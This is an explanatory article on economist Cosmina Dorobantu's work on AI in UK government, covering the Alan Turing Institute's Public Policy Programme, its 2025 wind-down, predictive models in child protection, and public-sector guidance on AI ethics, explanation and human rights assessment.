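# Cosmina Dorobantu on AI in Government

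## Dorobantu's career and the Turing's Public Policy Programme

Cosmina Dorobantu is an economist who works on how governments can use artificial intelligence (AI) and how they should regulate it. She has been Professor in Practice at the Data Science Institute of the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE) since September 2025. Before that she spent more than seven years at the Alan Turing Institute (the Turing), the UK's national institute for data science and AI, which opened in 2015. She and the political scientist Helen Margetts founded and led the Turing's Public Policy Programme, a research group that built AI tools for public bodies and advised them on ethics and regulation. Most of Dorobantu's work on AI and public policy dates from her years at the Turing, and most of it was done with others.

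Dorobantu started her career in business. According to ITIF's *Cosmina Dorobantu*, a Washington think tank's biography of her, she spent five years at Google, where she helped decide how the company should invest and do business in Africa, the Middle East and Eastern Europe. She then co-founded Aurora Energy Research, which models energy markets. She also has a doctorate in economics from Oxford. CogX's *Cosmina Dorobantu*, a conference biography, mentions an early project with the European Commission in which she used Google data to measure barriers to online trade between EU countries. The findings informed the EU's digital policy package.

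Her advisory posts have mostly been in finance, trade and London government. LSE's *Professor Cosmina Dorobantu* lists posts on the Mayor of London's Data Advisory Board, the Department for International Trade's Trade and Economy Panel, and the AI Public-Private Forum, where the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority took advice on AI in financial services. She has also advised the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science on long-term strategy, and given expert evidence to parliamentary committees. IGC's *Cosmina Dorobantu* lists her as a current senior adviser to the International Growth Centre, a development economics body.

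It is unclear whether she still has a post at Oxford. The ITIF biography, from around April 2024, lists her as a Research Associate of the Oxford Internet Institute since 2018. Oxford Internet Institute's *Governing in the Age of AI* still lists her as a member of that research group, but with her old Turing title and a line about her joining the Turing "five years ago", so the text probably dates from about 2023. The IGC biography lists her LSE post but no Oxford one.

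When LSE (2025) announced Dorobantu's appointment, it said she would play "a leading role in shaping" its new Global Institute for Technology and Society, which is to bring AI research and the social sciences together. In her own statement, Dorobantu argued that AI models are about people and affect people, so the disciplines that study people should help steer the technology. LSE has since appointed Margetts to set up and lead the institute. Dorobantu's LSE profile lists no separate title for her there.

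### How the programme worked

Dorobantu joined the Turing in January 2018 to set up the Public Policy Programme, which launched that May. The launch announcement, Oxford Internet Institute's *OII's Professor Helen Margetts to lead new programme* (2018), stated three purposes: to work with policymakers on long-running "wicked" problems, to develop ethical foundations for using data in policy, and to "restore government's role as a leader in tech innovation". The third was based on history, since government money had helped to produce the internet and the iPhone, and government departments were early users of large computer systems in the 1960s. Margetts was the director, and Dorobantu was her deputy in the early years and later co-director.

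The team let officials set much of the agenda. In *Rethink government with data science and AI* (2022), slides for a 2020 winter school, Dorobantu describes meetings with hundreds of policymakers. The team asked them what kept them up at night, why they could not answer those questions themselves, what data and expertise they had, and what the ethical problems were. Four aims came out of this:

- Use data science and AI to inform policy decisions. One example was a model of the labour market, which the programme worked on with the business department.
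- Improve public services. The later studies of how much routine government work AI could automate belong here.
- Build ethical foundations for the use of AI in government, above all through the guidance for the public sector that the programme first published in 2019.
- Contribute to the policy that governs AI itself. The programme advised on the government's principles for AI regulation, for instance, and the Turing led the pilot of the AI Standards Hub, a national initiative on technical standards.

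Machine learning and agent-based models come up throughout this work. Machine learning is software that finds patterns in data and uses them to classify or predict, without a hand-written rule for each case. An agent-based model (Dorobantu also says "agent computing") is a simulation of many individual actors, such as workers and firms, that officials can use to test a policy before trying it on real people.

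Dorobantu argued in the slides that departments needed outside researchers because governments lacked in-house experts, could not match private salaries, and had trouble judging the work of the contractors they hired instead. Past IT disasters had also made officials wary. She supported the first point with a count of data scientists on LinkedIn in October 2019, which showed 37 at the Department for Education but only one at the Department of Health and Social Care. The count is a rough measure, since it misses anyone without a profile.

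The programme took only public money, most of it from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Helen Margetts*. Dorobantu told UKAuthority, a public-sector technology outlet, that because the Turing paid for the team, the researchers had some spare capacity. They could respond fairly quickly when a public body came to them, and could do some projects for free.

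The programme's researchers also tried not to become a permanent presence. Dorobantu said a consultancy might build the same system for 20 different departments, but "my researchers want to build a system and move on." They would build something once, train the public body's own staff to run it, hand it over, and encourage other departments to learn from it. This model is attractive on paper and directly addresses the shortage of in-house experts. Its success depends on how many departments kept their systems running after the researchers left, and the interview gives no figures on that.

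She also said that getting the data for a project was "still a problematic area", and that departments tended to copy what nearby colleagues had built when another department might have had a better solution.

The programme grew quickly, though the published figures are not fully consistent. In the winter school slides, Dorobantu counted a core team of seven, more than 25 projects, and more than 65 academics from ten universities. Seventy public bodies had asked for help by then, including 13 government departments, nine local authorities and eight police forces. The programme had about 50 researchers by the time of the UKAuthority interview, which must predate the break-up of the business department in early 2023. The ITIF biography lists more than 40 full-time employees and more than 70 affiliated researchers. In September 2025, LSE put the total at more than 55 full-time researchers, who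 had worked with over 100 public bodies. I would not read much into the apparent dip around 2024, since biographies go out of date and these count different things.

LSE also calls the programme the world's largest for research on AI in the public sector, without giving a comparison. Dorobantu made a narrower claim, telling UKAuthority that other countries might have university centres but none had a national centre with researchers dedicated to government work.

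### The Turing's change of direction

Both co-directors left in 2025, during a crisis that affected the whole institute. The crisis can be traced to a 2023 review, after which the Turing's board, in line with EPSRC's conditions, decided to concentrate on fewer projects. EPSRC then awarded the Turing £100 million over five years from April 2024. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025), managers reviewed more than 100 research projects and decided to close, spin out or complete 78 of them. The chief executive, Jean Innes, wrote that these decisions did not reflect on the quality of the work. The institute ran a deficit of £9.2 million that year and covered it from reserves.

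Many staff had lost confidence in the leadership by then. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones told the House of Lords in May 2025 that staff had sent a letter of no confidence at the end of 2024, alleging a "catastrophic decline in trust". He said that the chief technology officer and three of the four science and innovation directors had resigned. His speech appears in *Science and Innovation* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes the parliamentary record.

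In July 2025 Peter Kyle, the science and technology secretary, wrote to the Turing to demand a focus on defence, security and "sovereign" AI capabilities. The Turing is legally independent, but Kyle's letter made future government funding depend on delivery of this vision, according to Claridge's *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme* (2025). The Turing's leaders agreed to step up defence work while continuing with environment and health, The Stack reported. In August a whistleblowing complaint to the Charity Commission accused them of misusing public funds and creating a toxic working environment. The Commission opened a compliance case, according to Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025), and Innes announced her resignation in early September.

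On 3 September the government was asked in the Lords what assessment it had made of the Public Policy Programme's potential closure, "as suggested by the recent departure of both co-directors", and of what closure would mean for the Turing's charitable mission. In his reply on 19 September, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025), the minister Lord Vallance said that the Turing was an independent organisation, that it was consulting on how to concentrate on fewer projects, and that it was handling the consultations internally. He did not mention the programme. LSE had announced Dorobantu's appointment three days before his reply, without giving a reason for her move.

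There were other signs that policy research had fallen out of favour. Times Higher Education's *UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025) reported an allegation that the Turing's leaders had told staff at a meeting that ministers were not interested in digital society and policy. The Turing's October 2025 research plan named defence and national security, environment, and health as its priorities. The annual report still included policy as a "developing" Digital Society & Policy function that would respond to demand and bring in expertise from elsewhere, which seems a much smaller commitment than a standing team of 50 researchers.

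In 2026, *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, from UKRI, the public body that oversees EPSRC, found scientific excellence but judged value for money "not yet satisfactory". It recommended a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence. By 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026) was reporting "positive progress" on value for money.

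The programme's pages are still on the Turing's website, but the newest entry in the Alan Turing Institute's *Public policy impacts* dates from February 2025. Public policy is missing from the site's main research menu and from the description of the Turing's mission areas in an October 2026 job advert, in the Alan Turing Institute's *Vacancy Search Results*. This suggests that the programme, as Margetts and Dorobantu ran it, is no longer operating, although none of these sources is a notice of closure.

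### Did the Turing prepare government for AI?

Some critics thought the shake-up was overdue. Alex Chalmers, an editor at the magazine Works in Progress, wrote in UnHerd (2025) that researchers and former staff had long criticised the Turing for failing to prepare the government for major technological developments. He thought it was slow to see the importance of large language models, the technology behind generative AI systems such as ChatGPT, and "often seemed to get lost in highly politicized ethics debates". He had a higher opinion of the defence team, which drew on non-academics and worked directly with the security services. Ben Johnson of the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, told UKTN that the institute had "failed to deliver" (*Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ground up says think tank*, 2025).

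The Turing's defenders mostly argued about its scope. One employee told Times Higher Education that a single focus was "too narrow" for a national institute, because AI is useful across many national priorities. Clement-Jones argued that the country needs a body to give "dispassionate advice" on the ethical use of AI, and called a near-exclusive focus on defence a perversion of the Turing's original mission. These are reasons to want an institute with a policy programme, but they do not show that the Turing's programme was any good at preparing government.

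The programme's record is better evidence of its influence on government. Its listed impacts include guidance on explaining AI decisions, written with the Information Commissioner's Office; an analysis of abuse of footballers on Twitter, done with the regulator Ofcom; and a human rights assessment for AI systems, which the Council of Europe adopted in 2024. LSE says the programme's research also informed the Online Safety Act. The Turing and LSE chose these examples, but they still strongly suggest that the programme had some influence.

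Chalmers's criticism is stronger on language models. Judging by their headlines, none of the listed impacts from before 2023 is about them. The programme later turned to automation in government. In spring 2025, another Turing team spent six weeks building a small language model for the government that could run on a laptop, but by then ChatGPT had been out for more than two years. The two sides disagree about the value of the ethics work. Chalmers saw the Turing's ethics debates as a distraction, whereas Dorobantu told UKAuthority that the guidance on using AI in the public sector was the work she was most proud of.

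## What she says AI can and cannot do for government

Dorobantu's main argument is that governments should use AI for things people do badly, such as tracing how one policy affects another, and be much more careful with it in decisions about one person. She first made the case about a year after the programme launched, in *Rethink government with AI* (Margetts and Dorobantu, 2019), a *Nature* article that urged policymakers to use data to make public services responsive, efficient and fair. Flood's trade-press report, *Could AI be the only way to deliver truly personalised citizen services* (2019), highlighted their complaint that businesses were already exploiting the data people produce every day, while governments had been slow to follow.

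One of the three uses they proposed was personalising services, much as companies use past behaviour to predict what each customer is likely to want. Dorobantu's winter school slides, on the same theme, give two public-sector examples, teaching suited to each child and healthcare suited to each patient.

Another was forecasting. Governments have always forecast demand for schools and hospitals, but machine learning can also make predictions about a single street or person. The Turing's London air quality project was a less contentious example. Margetts and Dorobantu called forecasts about individuals controversial but thought them useful for directing help to people who need it.

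The third was simulation with agent-based models. Their example was the Bank of England's model of the housing market. In her slides, Dorobantu explains the idea using traffic. Instead of estimating congestion from population, roads and the state of the economy, the new approach simulates every vehicle on every road and lets the jams emerge. She also cites the economist Rob Axtell's replica of the US private sector, with 120 million workers, six million firms and three million job changes a month. Officials could run experiments on such a replica "without hurting anyone".

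The Turing used the same method to help developing countries pursue the UN's 17 sustainable development goals, which have 232 indicators. Progress on one indicator can help or hinder others. In the model, a central authority sets targets and divides a budget between policy areas. The officials in each area put some of their money into the policy and divert the rest. They learn from experience, including whether they get caught, and their chance of getting caught depends on the rule of law. The model separates a government's plan from what its officials do with the money, a distinction that published indicators cannot show. It also depends heavily on its assumptions, and its recommended budget could be wrong if real officials respond differently to the risk of punishment.

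### The facial recognition trial

Margetts and Dorobantu's main example of failure is the Metropolitan Police's 2017 trial of facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival, which draws over a million visitors. In the slides, Dorobantu described the result as a "ZERO success rate". The system produced 35 matches with a list of wanted people, and human reviewers rejected 30 of them as clear errors. Police stopped the other five people and checked their identities. Only one was the person on the list, and police no longer wanted that person because the list was out of date.

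The software matched the wrong faces. Separately, the police had not kept their list current, which better software would not have fixed. The figures don't include how many wanted people walked past the cameras unnoticed.

This kind of task is hard because almost nobody in a crowd is wanted, so even a system that seldom errs will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the cameras scanned 100,000 faces. Thirty-four false matches would then be an error rate of about 0.03%, but 34 of the 35 alerts would still be wrong.

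Margetts and Dorobantu drew five problems from the trial:

- Accuracy and expertise. A police force needs staff who can tell whether a system works before they use it on the public.
- High stakes. A bad film recommendation wastes an evening, whereas a bad match can lead the police to stop an innocent person. At the carnival they stopped four people who were not on the list.
- Transparency. The Information Commissioner's Office investigated police use of the technology, and one of the concerns was how little the public knew about it. (The programme later asked citizens' juries how much explanation people want from AI.)
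- Decisions about individuals. A forecast for a whole district can be useful even if it is wrong about many residents. A face match is about one person, who bears the whole cost of a mistake.
- Bias. If a system is less accurate for some groups, the police will wrongly stop more people from those groups.

More accurate software would help with some of this, but the police would still have to justify scanning a crowd, tell people about it and decide whose faces belong on the list.

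Margetts and Dorobantu still ended hopefully, claiming that a data-driven government might be fairer than one that relies on officials' judgment. The carnival case does not support this claim, because the human reviewers caught most of the machine's errors.

### Working with AI instead of racing it

Dorobantu and Margetts made the fairness claim more strongly two years later in *AI for policy* (2021), an essay for the Foundation for Science and Technology. It started from the 2016 match in which DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Dorobantu and Margetts thought such contests had led the public to see AI as a rival, and that the more valuable question was how human and artificial intelligence could complement each other for the public good.

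They now listed five areas, adding measurement and ethics to the original three. Measurement matters because official statistics can take months or years to compile, while machine learning can detect a change as it happens. Their best example of collaboration was detecting online hate speech, where models improve significantly when human annotators work alongside them. Their examples of forecasting were predicting which restaurant is likely to fail its next food safety inspection and which water pipe is likely to crack.

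Dorobantu and Margetts accepted that critics of machine learning in criminal justice and child protection were right about privacy invasion and unlawful discrimination. But they argued that people make biased decisions too, and that AI systems learn their biases from people. If developers treat ethics as part of the science, the same systems can reveal those biases, and reducing them "could be AI's most important contribution to the public good".

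This idea is sensible, because a department can run a model on thousands of past cases and look for differences between groups, which is hard to do with the private reasoning of hundreds of officials. But after a department finds a bias, someone still has to change the decisions, and the essay gives no example of a public body that did so. The essay also describes AI as a field "anchored in statistics" that produces insights from data, which fits the tools of 2021 better than the generative AI that came soon after.

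### Three principles for public-sector data science

*Resilient government requires data science reform*, published in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2022, is the most technical version of her argument. In it, Ben MacArthur (a mathematician at Southampton and the Turing), Dorobantu and Margetts argued that governments had inherited the wrong kind of AI. From the 1980s, many governments had used technology mainly to cut costs. They outsourced the work, lost their technical staff and split up departments in ways that stopped data from flowing between them. Meanwhile, AI researchers tried to reproduce what an intelligent person can do, and companies provided much of the funding.

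Neither is much help in a pandemic, when no single expert understands the whole problem and there may be no "right" answer. MacArthur and colleagues wanted governments to stop concentrating on automating what people already do well. Two years later, Margetts, Dorobantu and Bright (2024) had a rather different emphasis, making the case for more productive public services in *How to Build Progressive Public Services with Data Science and Artificial Intelligence*.

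Their first principle was to get more out of scarce data. Transfer learning, a branch of machine learning, reuses what a model has learned in one domain to help in another. A health department might train a model of asthma admissions in a city with good records, then adjust it for a rural county that has only a few hundred cases. The county would get a usable forecast without collecting years of data. The risk is that the two places differ in some way the few local cases do not reveal. MacArthur and colleagues admitted that policymakers did not yet use the method widely. They also wanted citizens to have a say in how governments collect data, and recommended protecting privacy with techniques such as synthetic data, which imitates real records.

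The second principle was to combine models in an ensemble, where each model has its own data or assumptions and their outputs feed into a joint answer. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention forecast Covid-19 cases and deaths this way. Each model can be fairly crude because their separate errors partly cancel out. Analysts can also add or drop models as events change. The errors will not cancel if all the models share a gap, such as the same missing data.

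Dorobantu likes ensembles partly because of how governments handled the pandemic. She told UKAuthority that epidemiological and economic models "don't talk to each other", and that joining them up would show how health measures affect the economy and how economic measures affect health. She said our brains "can't do that very well".

The third principle was to model causes. MacArthur and colleagues relied on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who describes a ladder with three rungs. Models on the bottom rung find associations, and those on the middle rung predict what would happen if somebody intervened. Those on the top rung can estimate what would have happened if somebody had acted differently.

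A policy is an intervention, so a model of associations is the wrong tool for choosing one. Suppose children whose families get frequent visits from social workers are more likely to end up in care. A model of associations can use visits to predict care quite well. But social workers visit those families because they are in trouble, so it would be a serious mistake to conclude that fewer visits would keep children at home. The association could also vanish as soon as the department changed its visiting policy.

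MacArthur and colleagues concluded that bottom-rung models can help officials understand patterns, but that officials should not use them to set policy, or consult them when a decision is delicate or a mistake would have serious consequences. They added that explaining the model's output afterwards does not change this. They preferred models with causal mechanisms to black boxes, however accurate the black box.

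The first half of that rule is hard to dispute, but the second is very strict. A food inspector with time for ten visits needs to know which restaurants are likely to fail, and an association is often good enough for that. Child protection has higher stakes but involves a similar decision, since social workers cannot visit every reported family.

### The test of child protection

By 2020 Dorobantu was treating this as an open question. In *Machine learning in children's social care*, slides for the same winter school, Dorobantu (2022) asked whether social services should use machine learning at all, whether they could do it right, and what should happen next. She listed greater consistency and objectivity between cases and between social workers as the advantage, and raised concerns about human agency, wellbeing and social justice.

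Her practical questions were whether the records mirrored the population and were recent, what exactly the model should predict, and whether social workers would have the training to use it. She wanted national rules on responsible design, consent from the people affected, and more use of data to find out why families need social care. Her Turing colleague David Leslie had just led a review of the same subject for What Works for Children's Social Care, a research body. The review, *Ethics Review of Machine Learning in Children's Social Care* (Leslie, Holmes and colleagues, 2020), drew on a roundtable with 31 participants and a workshop with ten family members who had been through the system.

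She was blunter in her later interview with UKAuthority, saying "I'm nowhere near convinced we have the right data or tools". Some private companies were offering such systems to councils, which she said she would not dare to do. She explained that minorities are over-represented in council records, while "a middle class white kid at risk of harm" is easier to miss. The records also list risks and harms but leave out what is good about a child's home.

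What Works published the main English evidence in September 2020. In *Machine learning in children's services*, Clayton, Sanders and colleagues (2021) described building 24 models with four local authorities to predict eight outcomes, such as whether a child would go on to a child protection plan. They tested the models on cases with known outcomes that had not been used to build them. None of the models reached the pass mark they had set beforehand, which was 0.65 for average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model ranks the children truly at risk above the rest.

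On average the models missed four in five children at risk, and six in ten of their warnings were wrong, according to Community Care's *'No evidence' machine learning works well in children's social care, study finds*. Most of the outcomes were rare, affecting 2–7% of cases. If 50 out of 1,000 cases were going to get worse, a model with those error rates would flag 25 children, ten of them correctly, and miss 40 of the 50 at risk. Its warnings would be much more accurate than picking names at random, which would be right about one time in 20. But a social worker who took the lack of a warning as reassurance would overlook most of the children in danger.

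Adding the text of social workers' reports did not reliably help. Michael Sanders, who had found a large benefit from text in an earlier study of one borough, told Community Care he was surprised by "just how bad" the models were. Hackney council had already dropped a commercial system in 2019 because it did not deliver the expected benefits. Clayton and colleagues thought more cases might improve just over half of their models, and they did not rule out that machine learning could work here.

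They tested the predictions alone, without social workers using them. A randomised trial in the United States has since tested social workers and predictions together, with more encouraging results. In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied 4,681 children reported to child protection in a Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the team could also see a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of removal to foster care within two years. The model used family history, but not race or the new allegation. Teams were free to ignore the score, but consulted it in at least 73% of cases.

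Grimon and Mills then looked at hospital records. Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer admissions for injuries, but this result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was just significant (p = 0.046). The researchers had registered the six measures in advance, but not the way they combined them. There is therefore some evidence of a benefit, but it is not strong, and it comes from a single, mostly white and fairly well-off county.

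With the score, the teams got better at picking the children who later turned out to be at risk of harm, although they did not investigate more families overall or high-scoring children more often. Their notes suggest that having a family's history summed up in one number left them freer to discuss what had changed. Many of the highest-scoring children had also had a recent investigation, so another visit might have achieved little. Grimon and Mills estimate that a rule forcing teams to investigate high scorers would probably have done worse than letting the teams decide.

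The Colorado score is a bottom-rung model that predicts who is at risk, not who would benefit from a visit. Letting it determine the decisions would probably have been a mistake, as MacArthur and colleagues warned. But it informed high-stakes decisions and seems to have done some good, because the social workers supplied the causal judgment that the model lacked. This counts against MacArthur and colleagues, since it makes a blanket ban on such uses look too strict.

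The trial is also the best available test of the claim that data could make government fairer. Without the score, teams investigated low-risk Black children far more often than other children at similar risk, but with it the rates were about the same. The gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also shrank by roughly 50–80%. However, the sample included only 170 Black children, and the reductions in the harm gaps are not statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result, which Grimon and Mills traced to a software error and withdrew. The trial showed no sign that a model trained on skewed records made things worse, which was one of Dorobantu's fears. If the fairness claim holds up, it will apply only to officials who use data, as in the 2021 essay, not to data that replaces officials.

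Her caution about buying these systems still seems right, because so few of them have been tested this way. In *Beware the algorithm*, Burke, Knowles and Ashworth (2026) reviewed 37 studies of predictive tools in children's services. Most of the models lacked transparency, and the studies gave little information on error rates and rarely examined bias or the harm that false alarms do to families. Sanders had asked developers in 2020 to publish this kind of information. The government also lacked information. In *AI & technology in children's social care* (2026), the Department for Education asked councils between March and May which tools they were using and what impact the tools had.

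### Social science and the direction of AI

Since moving to LSE, Dorobantu has turned from what AI can do for government to who should shape AI. In *Why AI needs social science*, a blog post from late September, Dorobantu and Margetts (2025) repeated the case she had made on joining LSE, that social science should help steer AI. They added that AI could transform social science, as it has the natural sciences. When LSE announced her appointment, Dorobantu said she wanted to build an institute that "champions the social sciences and solidifies their place in AI advancement". The page of LSE's Data Science Institute now lists her as co-director and Margetts as director.

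She took the theme to a public panel on 24 November 2025 with Margetts, the environmental economist Marion Dumas and LSE's president, Larry Kramer. The announcement, LSE's *AI, technology and society* (2025), made the same two points as her appointment statement. It backed the first, that AI is about people, with the trillions of fragments of human communication that developers use to train the most advanced models. (It also listed Dorobantu as a Turing OII Fellow at Oxford, so she still had a post there at the time.)

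The second point, that AI affects people, is the stronger reason to involve social scientists. It takes social science to find out what a system does to the people who use it or are subject to it. Developers don't need a sociologist to train a model on human writing, and the field made much of its progress that way. Two economists carried out the Colorado trial, and they could not have learned from measures of accuracy alone that social workers would do better by considering the score than by simply following it.

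## Guidance on AI ethics, explanation and human rights

Councils considering machine learning for child protection often had nobody equipped to decide whether to use it. Dorobantu told Trendall (2019), a journalist at Civil Service World, that the question usually fell to the person who ran the IT system, and "they're not in a position to answer".

The programme wrote several guides for people in that position. Dorobantu helped lead the group that produced them, but colleagues did most of the writing. She is credited on three later reports, about regulators, finance and trade.

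### The ethics and safety guide

David Leslie alone wrote the first guide, *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019), while Dorobantu was the programme's deputy director. That June, the government published a summary of it as the ethics chapter of *A guide to using artificial intelligence in the public sector*, by the Government Digital Service and the Office for Artificial Intelligence. In the foreword, ministers said a review had found that teams building AI systems needed more specific advice.

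Leslie starts with four values: respect people's dignity, connect with them openly, care for their wellbeing, and protect justice and the public interest. A team should use these to decide whether a project is ethically acceptable. The scrutiny needed depends on the stakes, so a spam filter needs less than a system that looks for cancer in blood samples.

The values are too general to tell a team how to build anything, so Leslie adds four principles:

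- Fairness. At a minimum, the system must not discriminate. The team needs representative data, variables it can justify, equitable results, and users with enough training to apply the system without bias.
- Accountability. People must answer for every stage of the work, and keep records that let others audit it.
- Sustainability. The team must keep checking the system's effects on people and society. Leslie includes technical safety here, meaning accuracy, reliability, security and robustness.
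- Transparency. The team must be able to explain a result in everyday language to the person it affects, and to justify both the result and the way they built the system.

Fairness is the hardest of these to define. Leslie lists six formal definitions and warns that they conflict. Suppose a benefits office uses a model to look for fraud in two groups of 1,000 claimants, with 100 fraudulent claims in one group and 50 in the other. In both groups the model catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags 10% of honest claimants, so it treats the groups equally on those two measures. But 47% of its flags are correct in the first group (80 of 170), and only 30% in the second (40 of 135). When fraud rates differ, a model that catches some fraud and wrongly flags some honest people cannot treat the groups equally on all three measures. Leslie leaves the choice of definition to the team, but wants them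 to publish it in plain language.

Leslie is stricter about opaque models. If a model draws on social or demographic data and nobody can check whether its inferences are discriminatory, he says the team should choose a more transparent one. This was a reasonable rule for the prediction models of 2019, but it is much harder to apply to generative AI. The December 2025 version of the UK Government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework* accepts that fully explaining a large language model's output can be impossible, and that common explanation techniques may not work on such models. Read literally, Leslie's rule would keep language models out of a lot of casework.

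Leslie also worried that some officials using these systems would trust them too much and stop looking for mistakes, while others would ignore useful evidence because a machine produced it. He recommended teaching officials how statistical predictions work and where they fail, and designing the systems to show how uncertain their predictions are.

The most practical part of the guide is about keeping records. The team carries out a "stakeholder impact assessment" three times. For a child protection model, it would first write down which families the model could harm and whether the outcome the model predicts is a fair stand-in for a child being at risk. Before launch, the team would check those answers against the test results, publish the assessment, and set dates for a public consultation and a review. After launch, it would compare the assessment with what happened to families.

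A digital "process log" brings these assessments together with records of the data, the tests and the monitoring. The governance plan behind it sets out who is involved in each step and when they must follow up. If a family complained, the council could find out who had approved the definition of risk and what evidence they had.

This would mean that the decision is no longer left to a lone IT administrator. But Leslie was writing for a team of data scientists, engineers, product managers, delivery managers and experts in the policy area, and few small councils have all of these people.

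The guide is still current. The UK Government's 2025 AI Playbook calls it the national guidance on AI ethics and safety in the public sector, and the December 2025 framework directs officials to it. Programme staff have also expanded it into a series of eight practical workbooks, as the 2021 National AI Strategy recommended. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) introduces the series. For 2026, the Government Digital Service's *Guidance for AI adoption* promised an interactive version of the government's own framework and a panel to advise on responsible AI.

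### Explaining decisions made with AI

In 2018 the government asked the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, and the Turing to help organisations explain AI decisions to the people affected. They published the guidance, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, in 2020 under their institutional names. Dorobantu spoke publicly about the citizens' juries that informed it, but she is not a named author.

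The juries met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 members of the public, who spent five days hearing from expert witnesses, questioning them and discussing the issues. According to HERC, a health data research centre in Manchester that helped run the juries, jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys to transplant patients, screening job applicants, and making decisions in criminal justice. For each use, they chose between three systems that differed in accuracy and in how explainable their decisions were.

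Jurors preferred accuracy in the two medical cases. In recruitment and criminal justice, they thought explanation was as important as accuracy, or more important. Those who favoured accuracy mentioned the consequences of a wrong decision and the chance to make services more efficient. Those who favoured explanation said it would help people improve their prospects and make it easier to find bias. The ICO and the Turing concluded in the ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019) that context matters and that no single kind of explanation suits every case.

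Thirty-six people are too few to measure public opinion, and they were choosing between imaginary systems, so their reasoning is more useful than their votes. A stroke patient needs the right treatment quickly and can do little with an explanation at that moment. A rejected job applicant can use one to challenge the decision or do better next time, and a benefit claimant is much more like the applicant than the patient.

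The guidance describes six types of explanation. Suppose a council uses a model to look for housing benefit claimants who have not declared a partner living with them. The model flags a claimant called Sara, and an official refuses her claim. The council could give her:

- A rationale explanation, which sets out the reasons for the decision in plain language. The model flagged her mainly because a credit record links a second adult to her address.
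- A responsibility explanation, which tells her who built and manages the system, who made the decision, and whom to ask for a human review.
- A data explanation, which covers the data behind her decision and the data that developers used to train the model. Here it reveals that the credit record is two years old and belongs to a former partner who has moved out.
- A fairness explanation, which describes what the council did to prevent bias and whether it treated her like similar claimants. It might compare how often the model wrongly flags men and women.
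- A safety and performance explanation, which covers the system's accuracy, reliability, security and robustness, including how many of its flags turn out to be wrong.
- An impact explanation, which describes how the council considered and monitors the system's effects on people, such as rent arrears after a mistaken refusal.

Sara needs the first three most. She can learn what went wrong from the reasons and the data, and where to take her complaint from the responsibility explanation. An auditor would care more about the other three, because one claimant cannot see from her own case whether the model is biased or often wrong. The guidance allows for these different needs. Organisations should choose which explanations to put first based on the setting, the data, the urgency, the effect on the person and the audience.

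It also distinguishes between explaining a particular result and explaining the process behind the system. A council could publish an excellent account of its testing without telling Sara why it refused her, and giving her those reasons would not show that it had tested the model properly.

The guidance gives advice on good practice and on complying with existing law. It was never a statutory code, as the ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* states. Parliament changed data protection law in June 2025, and the ICO put the guidance under review. The ICO then consulted until 29 May 2026 on separate draft guidance about automated decisions, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*.

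A more significant change will be a statutory code on AI and automated decision-making, which the ICO must prepare under regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026. The law firm Burges Salmon expected the code later that year (*Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*, 2026). The 2020 guidance is still useful, but an organisation designing a new system should expect the rules to change.

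### Human rights and the Council of Europe

Dorobantu told UKAuthority that the programme was moving from leading the national conversation on AI ethics to leading the international one, and cited its work on UNESCO's agreement on AI ethics and UNICEF's guidance on children. The programme did its most substantial international work for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union.

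Leslie and several colleagues wrote the primer *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021) for the Council while one of its committees was considering whether AI needed a new treaty. The primer explains the committee's thinking to readers without a legal or technical background, including nine principles, such as human dignity and accountability, and the rights and duties that might follow from each. It is still a readable introduction, but its account of what the law might contain is out of date because states have since negotiated a treaty.

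Leslie and his colleagues then proposed a way of assessing individual AI systems, which became HUDERIA, short for the human rights, democracy and rule of law impact assessment. Dorobantu was not an author of the primer or the proposal. HUDERIA has four main steps, which the housing benefit model can illustrate:

1. Analyse the risks in context. The council describes what the model is for, how developers built it and where officials will use it, then lists the rights it could affect, such as Sara's privacy and her home. If the risks are low, a lighter assessment may be enough. If they are very high, the council may decide not to build the model.
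2. Involve the people affected. The council works out who they are, pays particular attention to vulnerable groups, and consults them. Here it would talk to tenants and housing charities as well as its own staff.
3. Assess each possible harm. The council considers how serious the harm would be, how many people it would affect, how easily someone could reverse it, and how likely it is. Wrongful evictions might be rare, but a family can't easily get its old home back.
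4. Plan how to deal with the harms. The council tries to avoid a harm before settling for reducing it, and gives people a remedy if it happens anyway. It might require an official to confirm that a partner lives at the address before refusing a claim.

The council then repeats the assessment as the system or its surroundings change. Much of this is also in Leslie's 2019 guide, which calls for involving the public and repeating the assessment after launch. HUDERIA sets out a more structured way to compare harms, and adds effects on democracy and the rule of law. For instance, an assessor might ask whether claimants would still have a real chance to appeal.

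The Council's AI committee adopted the method in November 2024, and the Alan Turing Institute announced the decision the following week. The committee also planned a more detailed set of supporting tools. HUDERIA is not binding, unlike the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which requires its parties to assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A country can use HUDERIA for this, adapt it or choose another method, because the convention does not specify one.

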